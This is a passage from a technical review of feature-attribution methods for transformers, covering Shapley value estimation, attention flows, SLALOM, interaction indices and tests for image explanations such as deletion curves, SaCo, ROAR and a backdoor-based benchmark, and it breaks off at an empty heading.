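Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much sampled Shapley values vary between runs. They explained fine-tuned BERT-Base models on 500 texts from each of two datasets. Yelp-Polarity contains positive and negative restaurant reviews. MNLI contains sentence pairs, which the model classifies by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To hide a token, they replaced it with [PAD].

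Each explanation was repeated with five random seeds. Every pair of runs was compared using Spearman's rank correlation over all tokens and the number of tokens shared between their five highest-scoring ones. The last row of the table uses permutation sampling with 25 orders. Each order requires scoring the text again for every token added, so 25 orders take far more computation than 25 coalitions.

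| Method | Yelp, correlation | Yelp, shared top 5 | Yelp, seconds per text | MNLI, correlation | MNLI, shared top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 coalitions | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 |
| 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 |

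Yang and colleagues report that earlier work usually samples 25, 200 or 2,000 coalitions. With 200 coalitions, the explanations from two runs on the same Yelp review share about one of their top five words. A user who ran the method only once would not see this disagreement.

The correlation over all tokens may exaggerate the problem, because many words in a long review have scores near zero and their order hardly matters. But the small overlap in the top five shows that the important words change too.

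Stability was worse in longer texts and had already fallen considerably at 20 tokens. One reason is that KernelSHAP solves a regression with one unknown score per token. With 25 coalitions and more than 25 tokens, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so many sets of scores fit equally well. Yang and colleagues add that single words or short phrases can determine a text's label, and a small sample may miss the coalitions that show their effect.

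They also warn against using the squared difference between runs as a measure of stability. For KernelSHAP with 25 coalitions on Yelp, this difference rounds to 0.00, although the rankings have almost nothing in common. If most scores are tiny, small differences can reorder them.

### A BERT that predicts Shapley values

To avoid sampling for each new text, Yang and colleagues trained a second BERT to predict the scores. It reads the complete text, and a linear layer turns each token's final vector into one number. The model learns from finished estimates, whereas ViT Shapley learns from the outputs for sampled coalitions. The estimates came from the 25-order method. Yang and colleagues ran it on 25,000 Yelp reviews and used 9,815 existing explanations for MNLI.

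The trained model takes less than 50 milliseconds per text, about 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions. Nobody can compute exact Shapley values for texts of this length, so Yang and colleagues measured accuracy against the 25-order estimates. The table gives the rank correlation with these estimates and the mean squared error.

| Method | Yelp, correlation | MNLI, correlation | Yelp, squared error | MNLI, squared error |
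|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 coalitions | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| FastSHAP | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.008 | 0.190 |
| Trained BERT | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.000004 | 0.010 |
| Another run of 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.019 |

On Yelp, the trained model ranks words better than KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions. On MNLI it does worse than KernelSHAP, perhaps partly because it had fewer training examples. Permutation sampling with only three orders reached 0.60 on Yelp and 0.47 on MNLI. The trained model is about as accurate as that, and its advantage is speed.

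The squared error reported on Yelp looks too low. Two independent runs of the 25-order method differ because both contain random noise. Even a perfect predictor would differ from one run by that run's noise alone, so its squared error should be at least half the error between the two runs, or about 0.003. The reported value is several hundred times smaller, which suggests the two figures use different scales. Yang and colleagues treat the rank correlation as their main measure.

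The comparison with FastSHAP is also weak. Memory limits forced Yang and colleagues to train FastSHAP on one text at a time, with 32 coalitions. They argue that it therefore learns the unstable estimates that KernelSHAP produces with 32 coalitions. But ViT Shapley worked well with a FastSHAP loss and 32 coalitions per image, since the errors can average out over many training steps. The small batches or other training choices may explain the poor result on text.

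The trained model always gives the same scores for the same text, but a newly trained copy gives different ones, so using one fixed copy hides some of the randomness without removing it. Rankings from copies trained on the full data with different seeds had a correlation of 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. With a tenth of the data, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.45.

About 5,000 training examples were enough for good performance on Yelp. Computing the scores for each example takes 184 seconds, or almost eleven days for all of them on one graphics card. In that time, one could explain about 27,500 reviews with 2,000 coalitions each, so training saves time only if many predictions have to be explained.

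To test faithfulness, Yang and colleagues masked the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of tokens and measured the loss of accuracy. The trained model identified important tokens better than KernelSHAP with 200 coalitions, but worse than KernelSHAP with 2,000 or 8,000. Adding a few sampled orders can improve the model's scores for a particular text. On Yelp, adding five orders raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.71, but five orders without the trained model already reached 0.69.

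### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, propose a way to avoid sampling. They argue that attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's pipe-capacity method, produces Shapley values, while raw attention weights do not.

Their argument against raw weights starts from efficiency, the requirement that Shapley values sum to the total payoff. If the total attention each token receives were its Shapley value, the payoff would have to be the sum of all attention weights. The weights each token distributes add up to 1, so adding a token to any coalition would raise the payoff by 1. Every token would then have a Shapley value of 1, which contradicts the fact that some tokens receive more attention than others.

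This rules out one natural game, but Ethayarajh and Jurafsky go too far in claiming that no game works. Any list of numbers, such as 0.6 for "not" and 0.2 for "good", defines a game in which a coalition's value is the sum of its members' numbers. "Not" then adds 0.6 to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is 0.6. Any attribution is therefore a list of Shapley values for some game of this kind, and what matters is whether that game has anything to do with the model.

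For attention flow, the players are tokens in the same layer, and a coalition's value is the total flow through its members. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky compute the maximum flow once for the whole network. They argue that tokens in one layer don't send flow to each other, so blocking one leaves the others' flow unchanged. Each token therefore adds its own flow to any coalition it joins, so that flow is its Shapley value.

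Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, object that tokens in one layer can still compete for the same capacity further along the network. Suppose two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5. The total flow is then 0.5 with either token alone or with both. By symmetry, each token's Shapley value should be 0.25, but a maximum-flow algorithm may send 0.5 through one and nothing through the other.

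The same thing happens in the earlier example of attention flow, where "not" had a flow of 0.7 and "good" had 0.5. Their joint flow to [CLS] is only 0.8, because they share pipes in the second layer. Averaging each word's added flow over the two orders gives (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5 for "not" and (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 for "good". The separate flows are therefore not the Shapley values of the joint flow.

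Metzger and colleagues fix the theorem by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a coalition's value as the sum of these flows. The coalition of "not" and "good" then has a value of 1.2, which is more than the network can carry. The theorem now holds, but they call it trivial because it follows directly from defining the game as a sum.

None of these games describes the model's prediction. They use only the attention weights from the full text, so they don't show what BERT would output if a word were missing, and they give the same scores for the class "positive" as for "negative". The total flow into [CLS] from all the tokens is always 1, because the weights into each token sum to 1. This total therefore can't reflect the model's confidence, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say total flow does, though they acknowledge that it doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct.

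### A game on gradient-weighted attention

Eggen and colleagues bring the target class into the game by using gradients. For each layer and head, they multiply the attention matrix $A$ entry by entry with the gradient $G$ of the target logit, after setting negative gradients to zero. Averaging over $L$ layers and $H$ heads gives

$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{(\ell h)} \odot \bigl(G^{(\ell h)}\bigr)^{+}.$$

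TransMM uses the same products but multiplies the layers' matrices, whereas Eggen and colleagues average the products over layers. They turn $M$ into scores with three games, and each game needs only one forward and one backward pass to obtain $M$.

In the [CLS] version, the value of a coalition is the sum of the entries that link [CLS] to its members:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i\in S} M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}.$$

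Adding token $i$ to any coalition changes this value by

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}.$$

The Shapley value averages this change over all orders, but the change is the same every time, so $\phi_i = M_{\mathrm{CLS},i}$. If the entries for "not" and "good" are 0.12 and 0.03, their Shapley values are also 0.12 and 0.03. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation only returns the original values. The result may still be a good attribution, but its quality would come from the gradients and attention weights.

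The mutual version gives a coalition of two or more tokens the sum of $M_{ij} + M_{ji}$ over all pairs of its members. A single token is worth its diagonal entry $M_{ii}$. Eggen and colleagues derive a formula for the Shapley values that doesn't require listing the coalitions. For $N$ tokens, it simplifies to

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i}(M_{ij}+M_{ji}) + \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(M_{ii} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}M_{jj}\Bigr).$$

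Each token gets half the value of every pair it belongs to, plus a small correction for the single-token coalitions. The third version replaces $M_{ij}+M_{ji}$ with the larger of the two entries. Each pair still contributes a fixed number, whichever coalition it is in, so the same formula works with that number in place of the sum. Eggen and colleagues say that this version rules out a similar shortcut, and they sample 100 coalitions for each longer text, but the formula makes that sampling unnecessary.

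They tested the methods on BERT models for film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and news topics (AG News). For SST-2 texts of at most 15 tokens, they also computed exact Shapley values of the model's prediction, replacing hidden tokens with [MASK]. The table gives comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Grad-SAM is an earlier method that sums the entries of $M$.

| Method | SST-2, short texts | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
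|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.074 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Raw attention from [CLS] | 0.132 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.169 | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Mutual version | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.125 | 0.102 |
| [CLS] version | 0.209 | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.215 | – | – | – |

Exact Shapley values and SHAP perform almost equally well on the short texts, and the [CLS] version is within the margin of error of both. The [CLS] version also matches SHAP on the full SST-2 data. Raw attention from [CLS] performs much worse than SHAP and the [CLS] version on every dataset, although it beats Grad-SAM and the mutual version on IMDb. The mutual version's extra comparisons between words don't help on any dataset. A likely reason is that the classifier uses only [CLS], so attention between two words matters only if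 later layers carry the result to [CLS].

On IMDb, the [CLS] version clearly beats SHAP on comprehensiveness, but SHAP is better on sufficiency (0.179 against 0.208, where lower is better). Sampling error in long reviews may partly explain SHAP's lower comprehensiveness.

Another explanation may be that Eggen and colleagues rank tokens by absolute score. SHAP gives negative scores to words that oppose the predicted class. The test removes words with large negative scores early, which tends to raise the probability of the class and so lower SHAP's comprehensiveness. The [CLS] version has no negative scores, so it avoids this penalty. Ranking by signed scores would show how much of the [CLS] version's lead remains.

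## Can one score per token describe a transformer?

Every method so far gives each token a single score. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that transformers can't behave like a model that simply adds up the visible tokens' scores, and that each token needs two scores.

### Five copies of one word

For a text with words $t_1, \dots, t_n$, an additive model outputs

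$$F(t_1,\dots,t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(t_i),$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w_i(t_i)$ is the weight of word $t_i$ at position $i$. The output here is the log odds, which is the "positive" logit minus the "negative" one. If $b$ is zero and "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 everywhere, one copy gives 1.5 and five copies give 7.5.

A transformer with one layer and no position embeddings gives the same output for one copy of "perfect" as for five. When the input is $k$ copies of the word, they all have the same query, key and value vectors, so each gets an attention weight of $1/k$. If $v$ is the value vector, the attention output is $k \cdot \tfrac{1}{k}v = v$. The skip connection also adds the same vector for any $k$.

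Leemann and colleagues state this as a proposition. If texts can have up to $C \geq 2$ tokens and the additive model gives some word a nonzero weight at the second position or later, no one-layer transformer of this kind can match the additive model on every such text. The only additive models not ruled out are those that are constant or depend only on the first token. The result also covers transformers with multiple heads and decoders such as GPT-2, which classify from the last token.

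The argument extends to deeper models by induction. The first layer outputs the same vector at every position, regardless of the number of copies, so the second layer also receives identical vectors, and the same holds for every later layer.

Unlike this model, BERT has position embeddings, which make the copies of "perfect" different from each other. Leemann and colleagues argue that the feed-forward network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size can represent.

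The second difference is [CLS], which the proof treats as an ordinary token. The proof needs inputs made entirely of "perfect", but a real BERT input also contains [CLS], and this is enough to break the argument. Suppose [CLS] attends equally to itself and to $n$ words. Let its own value vector be $(1, 0)$ and let a word with weight $w_i$ have the value vector $(0, w_i)$. The attention output is then

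$$\left(\frac{1}{n+1},\; \frac{\sum_i w_i}{n+1}\right),$$

and dividing the second entry by the first gives $\sum_i w_i$, an additive model. The proof allows the layers after attention to compute any function, including this division. The example also weakens the argument about the number of texts, since a network can approximate division without storing a separate answer for each text. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out an additive BERT, and one has to check what trained models do.

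### What trained models do

Leemann and colleagues created texts averaging 15 words from a set of ten words with known weights, and drew each label using log odds given by the sum of the word weights. A fully connected network trained on these data roughly recovered the additive rule. But BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost the same output however many times "perfect" was repeated.

A four-layer BERT, for example, gave 2.5 for "perfect", 2.5 for "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst" and 0.0 for "worst perfect". To fit the first two outputs, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of zero in second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect", which is far from 0.0.

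Such inputs are unusual, since "perfect" made up only one word in twenty of the training data. On new texts like the training texts, a linear model fitted to the outputs of a 12-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.45. The true log odds of these texts have a variance of about 5.6, so if BERT's outputs vary by a similar amount, the linear model leaves only about 8% of the variation unexplained. Additive models thus fail clearly on repeated words but may be a fair approximation on more typical texts.

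### A value and an importance

The alternative that Leemann and colleagues propose is SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model. It gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and its output is the softmax-weighted mean of the values:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}.$$

A token's value is the log odds it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight relative to other tokens. Only differences between importances matter, so SLALOM fixes their sum.

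Suppose "good" has value 2 and importance 0, while "not" has value −1 and importance $\ln 3$. The exponentials are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the output is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25. Adding the values would give 1, which has the wrong sign. Repeating "good" without "not" leaves the output at 2, as in the example with "perfect".

If a model followed SLALOM exactly, three runs would reveal all the scores in this example. The single words give the values 2 and −1. The pair gives −0.25, from which the weight of "good" must be (−0.25 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/4, and so the importances differ by $\ln 3$. For real models this calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to many outputs in one of two ways:

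- The fast version runs the model on random pairs of words from the text and adjusts both scores by gradient descent to minimise the squared error.
- The high-fidelity version deletes up to five random tokens from the text. It then alternates between finding the best values for fixed importances and the best importances for fixed values.

SLALOM is also limited, because its output is a weighted mean of the words' values and so always lies between the smallest and the largest. Two words therefore can't produce a more negative output together than either does alone. In the running example, the log odds of "positive" are −0.41 for "not", 2.20 for "good" and −2.20 for both together. The last number lies outside the range of the first two, so SLALOM can't fit all three. It also can't represent a double negative, in which two negative words make a positive phrase. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge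 that SLALOM doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

### Tests of fidelity

An explanation's fidelity is how well it predicts the model's output when the input changes. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from reviews and used each explanation to predict the change in the output of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. For LIME, SHAP and LRP, the prediction was the sum of the removed tokens' scores. The high-fidelity version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than LRP, the next best method.

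SLALOM fits two numbers per token instead of one. Its high-fidelity version was also fitted to texts with a few tokens missing, which closely matches the test, while SHAP samples token subsets of all sizes and LRP uses no partial texts. A linear model fitted to the same lightly shortened texts would be a fairer baseline. The tested models had only two layers for IMDb and six for Yelp, so the advantage might differ for a full BERT.

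SLALOM has no such lead when only the ranking of tokens matters. The table gives the time per explanation and the deletion scores averaged over the three models (higher is better). SLALOM, LIME and SHAP each used 5,000 samples.

| Method | IMDb | Yelp | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLALOM, high-fidelity | 0.866 | 0.687 | 3.77 |
| SLALOM, fast | 0.852 | 0.801 | 2.03 |
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 | 11.56 |
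| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 | 0.02 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 | 3.93 |

SHAP is level with SLALOM on IMDb and ahead on Yelp. LRP comes close to both in a small fraction of the time.

For these rankings, Leemann and colleagues combine the two scores into $v_i e^{s_i}$. They conclude that this is proportional to the slope of the output when a token fades out, but their derivation gives $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, which is proportional to $v_i e^{s_i}$ only if the output $F$ is zero. For "not good", the slopes are +0.56 for "good" and −0.56 for "not", while the combined scores are 2 and −3. The combined score is therefore a rule of thumb, though it may still rank tokens usefully.

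Good rankings also don't show that SLALOM works because it resembles attention. The fast version of SLALOM scored 0.960 for deletion, compared with 0.802 for SHAP, on a feed-forward network that classifies reviews from word frequencies and has no attention.

The separate scores can still help find a model's weaknesses. Leemann and colleagues looked for important words with unexpectedly negative values in a BERT for film reviews and found "somehow", "anyway" and "surprised", among others. Four small edits, such as adding some of these words, changed one review's classification from positive to negative but left its content essentially the same.

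### Dividing credit or predicting outputs

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide the difference between one prediction and its baseline, not to predict the network's output on other inputs. Sarpong and Commey describe this difference as the target of most additive methods. The network doesn't have to be additive for the difference to be divided, just as business partners can divide a profit that none of them could have made alone.

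This reply also applies to one of Leemann and colleagues' tests. When texts repeated the word "perfect", SHAP scored each copy above its true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. But if BERT's output barely changes with the number of copies, each copy's equal share of that output has to shrink as the text gets longer. SHAP described the network correctly, but the network had failed to learn the additive rule.

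The reply is less convincing when people present SHAP as a simplified copy of the model. Eggen and colleagues quote SHAP's definition of an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model", which suggests that the scores should predict something.

The objection holds only as a warning that a token's score may not predict the effect of removing that token. Removing "good" from "not good" raises the probability of "positive" from 0.1 to 0.4, although the word's Shapley value of +0.05 suggests a slight decrease. This can happen in any network whose inputs interact. Softmax attention makes interactions especially common because each added token reduces the weight on the others.

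### Scores for pairs

One can keep the Shapley framework and add scores for pairs of tokens. The interaction of tokens $i$ and $j$, given a coalition $T$ of other tokens, is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

"Not good" has no other tokens, so the interaction is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7. Together with the words' separate effects and the starting probability, this interaction reproduces the model's output for all four coalitions. The Shapley values already include the interaction, so adding it to them would count it twice.

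In longer texts, the Shapley interaction value averages over all coalitions of the other tokens:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

In "not really good", for instance, the interaction of "not" and "good" might be −0.7 without "really" and −0.5 with it. Both cases have weight 1/2, so the interaction value is −0.6. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki et al., 2026) gives the general form for groups of any size. *MultiSHAP* (2025) uses interactions to build a matrix with one entry for each pair of image patch and word.

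An interaction can also come from the scale of the output. Suppose that two favourable words each multiply the odds of "positive" by 9, starting from a probability of 0.5. One word raises the probability to 0.9 and both raise it to 0.988, so the interaction is 0.988 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.31. It is negative only because a probability can't exceed 1, and in log odds it is zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) therefore fits its linear surrogate to log odds, which it describes as a more natural target for a sum. Changing the scale doesn't remove the interaction in "not good", which is about −4 in log odds.

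### Estimating interactions

Computing exact interaction values, like computing exact Shapley values, requires the model's output for all $2^n$ coalitions. There are also more interaction values to estimate, since 20 words form 190 pairs and 196 patches form 19,110.

Thies and colleagues describe a trade-off between earlier estimators. SHAP-IQ reuses every sampled coalition for every interaction, which is fast but noisy. The bound on its variance grows with $\log n$ for single tokens, but with $n^{k-1}$ for groups of $k \geq 2$ tokens. KernelSHAP-IQ extends KernelSHAP's regression with a term for each interaction. It is more accurate but needs enough coalitions to fit all the terms.

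Their own method, ProxySHAP, trains decision trees to predict the model's output from which tokens are visible. The trees' interactions can be computed exactly and quickly. An optional second step uses the sampled coalitions to estimate how much these interactions differ from the model's. Thies and colleagues recommend this correction mainly for fewer than 30 players, because in larger games its noise can outweigh the benefit.

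Across 54 datasets, including some with vision transformers and language models, ProxySHAP had lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ and *ProxySPEX* (2025), another tree-based method. Thies and colleagues computed exact values by listing all coalitions only for games with at most 25 players, so accuracy for a full grid of 196 patches remains uncertain.

They also explained how CLIP matches 200 images with their captions, treating 60 to 72 patches and words as players and running the model 1,000 to 100,000 times per pair. They estimated Banzhaf interactions, which weight all coalitions equally. The version without the correction gave the best balance of speed and quality on insertion and deletion tests. Adding the correction made the method about ten times slower without improving the results.

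Modelling interactions can also improve estimates of ordinary Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression, so the regression no longer has to fit those effects with single-token scores alone. Adding these terms consistently reduced estimation error in the paper's tests, which included 14-word review excerpts classified by DistilBERT. The improvement was smaller with 60 or more players, because the sample could support only a few of the possible three-way terms.

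For longer texts, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) assumes that only a few combinations of words matter. In the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", methods with one score per word give "never" and "fails" positive scores but don't show that the two words work together as a double negative. SPEX chooses which words to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals, so it can identify the influential combinations without testing every one.

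Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with a fine-tuned DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets with a Llama model. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs for randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that give each feature one score. On shorter reviews, methods that score every pair of words found the most influential words about as well as SPEX. SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, but with the settings in these experiments, a 64-word text requires roughly 20,000 model runs.

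## How are explanations of images tested, and do the tests agree?

AttnLRP scored more than twice as high as TransMM in one removal test on ViT but 20 points lower in another. Such conflicts are common because the tests are based on different assumptions about what a good explanation map should do.

### A deletion curve by hand

For example, a photograph of a boat can be divided into four equal regions: water, hull, sky and shore. With all four visible, the ViT that recognises boats by the water around them gives "boat" a probability of 0.90. One map ranks the water first, then the hull, sky and shore. Another puts the hull before the water, as a person might. The deletion test removes the regions in each map's order.

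| Share removed | Water first | Hull first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area under the first curve is

$$0.25\times\Bigl(\frac{0.90}{2}+0.30+0.10+0.05+\frac{0.05}{2}\Bigr)=0.23,$$

and the area under the second is 0.33. Lower is better, so the test prefers the map that starts with the water, which is correct for this model.

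The curve depends only on the order of the regions, so a map that gives the water 0.50 and the hull 0.30 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.97 and 0.01. The curve also shows little about the sky and the shore, because they disappear only after the probability is near its minimum. Insertion has a similar weakness, since the regions added last change the probability little once the model has recognised the boat. Both tests also assume that the model responds sensibly to a partly empty image.

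### Comparing scores with effects

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* that a deletion curve can fail to distinguish an explanation from random scores. They removed pixels from a photograph of a bird in three different orders, set by Chefer and colleagues' method, raw attention and random scores. Removing 30% of the pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 in all three cases. On larger datasets, random maps did about as well as some established methods on the usual removal tests, and sometimes better.

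One reason may be that the random scores belong to single pixels. Removing 30% of the pixels at random damages nearly every patch, whereas removing 30% according to a map with one score per patch leaves most patches intact. Integrated gradients did best when Wu and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels first, but worst when they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, a test in which the prediction should change little. The same effect could explain this odd result, because integrated gradients also score single pixels.

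The alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, SaCo, removes each group of pixels separately:

1. Sort the pixels by score and divide them into equal groups, usually ten.
2. Replace one group with the image's mean colour, record the drop in probability and restore the group before replacing the next.
3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between the two totals. Otherwise, subtract it.
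4. Divide the result by the sum of all the differences.

The coefficient lies between −1 and 1 and averages zero for random scores. In the boat example, suppose the first map gives the four regions scores of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and removing each region on its own lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.20, 0.00 and 0.05. Only the sky and the shore are in the wrong order. The differences in score between all pairs of regions add up to 1.50. The sky and shore differ by 0.10, which counts as negative, so the coefficient is (1.40 − 0.10)/1.50 = 0.87. Swapping the scores of the water and the hull lowers the coefficient to 0.60.

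Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on the ImageNet models ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. The table gives the average coefficient for eight of the methods. ATTCAT is another method that uses attention, and CP-LRP is the relevance-propagation method of Ali and colleagues.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransMM | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
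| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

Adding gradients raises the coefficient most. With ten groups, adding them to the last layer's attention raises it from 0.18 to 0.38, while combining attention across all layers without gradients raises it only to 0.25. But the ranking of methods depends on the number of groups. ATTCAT is slightly below rollout with five groups, but almost level with TransMM when there are twenty.

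SaCo's rankings correlate at only about 0.2 with those of the older removal tests, which correlate with each other at 0.48 on average. SaCo therefore measures something different, but it isn't necessarily a better test of faithfulness. It still paints over pixels, and when a map scores individual pixels, the pixels in each group may be scattered across the image. Painting over any group then damages many patches, so the drops may be similar whatever the scores are. This could be why CP-LRP scores near zero on SaCo, although it almost matched TransMM in Achtibat and colleagues' test on ViT.

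### Removing and retraining

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to prevent errors caused only by a model's unfamiliarity with images that have missing pixels. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has seen missing pixels in training, they should no longer cause errors just by being unfamiliar. A large loss of accuracy is evidence that the map identified pixels that matter.

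But the retrained model may rely on different evidence from the original. Suppose the original model recognises boats by the water around them, and a map correctly highlights the water in every photograph. When ROAR removes the water, the new model can learn to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy then stays high, and the correct map gets a poor score. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object to retraining for this reason in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, arguing that an evaluation should test an explanation against the model it explains.

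The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as the parachute-shaped holes did in the tests of ViT Shapley. ROAR is therefore better for measuring whether a map covers all the useful evidence in a dataset than for finding what one trained ViT used. It also takes a lot of computation, because it requires retraining models for each attribution method.

### Planting the right answer

Neither deletion nor ROAR compares a map with a known correct answer. Yang and colleagues create one by planting a backdoor, a pattern that controls the model's prediction:

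1. Add the pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and change their labels to a chosen class, such as "frog".
2. Retrain the model until the trigger reliably makes it predict "frog".
3. Explain the "frog" prediction for a new image that contains the trigger.
4. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the same pixels from the image without the trigger.
5. Measure how much of the trigger the map found and how far the prediction returns to normal.

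Suppose the "frog" logit is 1 for the clean image, 8 with the trigger and 3 after the replacement. Then (3 − 1)/(8 − 1) ≈ 29% of the trigger's effect remains. Yang and colleagues also check whether the true class recovers, because a method could otherwise score well by finding pixels whose replacement lowers the "frog" logit without restoring the correct prediction.

The replacement pixels come from the original photograph, so the repaired image looks more natural than one with black squares. The test assumes that the trigger alone causes the prediction. Yang and colleagues support this assumption by reporting attack success rates of up to 100% and by placing the trigger over varied image content.

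A trigger is a simple shortcut, and a method that finds it may do worse when the evidence is spread over a whole animal. The comparison covers nine methods based on gradients, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. It excludes relevance propagation, Shapley methods and methods that use attention weights, so it leaves most of the methods designed for ViT unranked.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

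In a preprint from August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on eight networks, using 1,000 images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. Besides ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50, they included:

- Swin, which restricts attention to windows.
- PVT-v2 and MaxViT, which reduce the cost of attention in other ways.
- MobileViT, which combines attention with convolutions.
- Two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention.

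Nishankar and colleagues ran rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16, and the table shows part of the results for that model. The second column gives the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object's bounding box. The third gives the share of the map's total score that fell inside the object's outline, which they measured only for gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family.

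| Method | Peak in the box | Score on the object | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |

Grad-CAM's peak falls inside the object's box 93% of the time, but this can easily happen by chance because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. Only 56% of Grad-CAM's total score lies on the object, although that is about three times what a random map achieves. The gap between the two results is larger on Swin, where the peak is always inside the box but only 51% of the score is on the object. Both tests also depend on the assumption that the model relies on the object.

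The instability test is based on the idea that nearly identical images should have nearly identical explanations. It alters each image slightly three times and records the largest change in the map. A map that was the same for every image would get a perfect score of zero. Rollout is the most stable method, but its maps are nearly flat, and the peak falls inside the box hardly more often than a random point.

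If a small alteration to an image changes the model's prediction, a faithful explanation should change too, so a large change in the map doesn't always mean there is a flaw in the method. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, therefore counts only cases in which the prediction stays the same.

Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, divides by a sum of higher derivatives, which can be close to zero when every patch attends to every other. A few images then dominate its average instability. In a rerun on 100 images with ViT-B/16, its median instability was 2.0, but one image reached 523.

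#### A faithfulness test that measured noise

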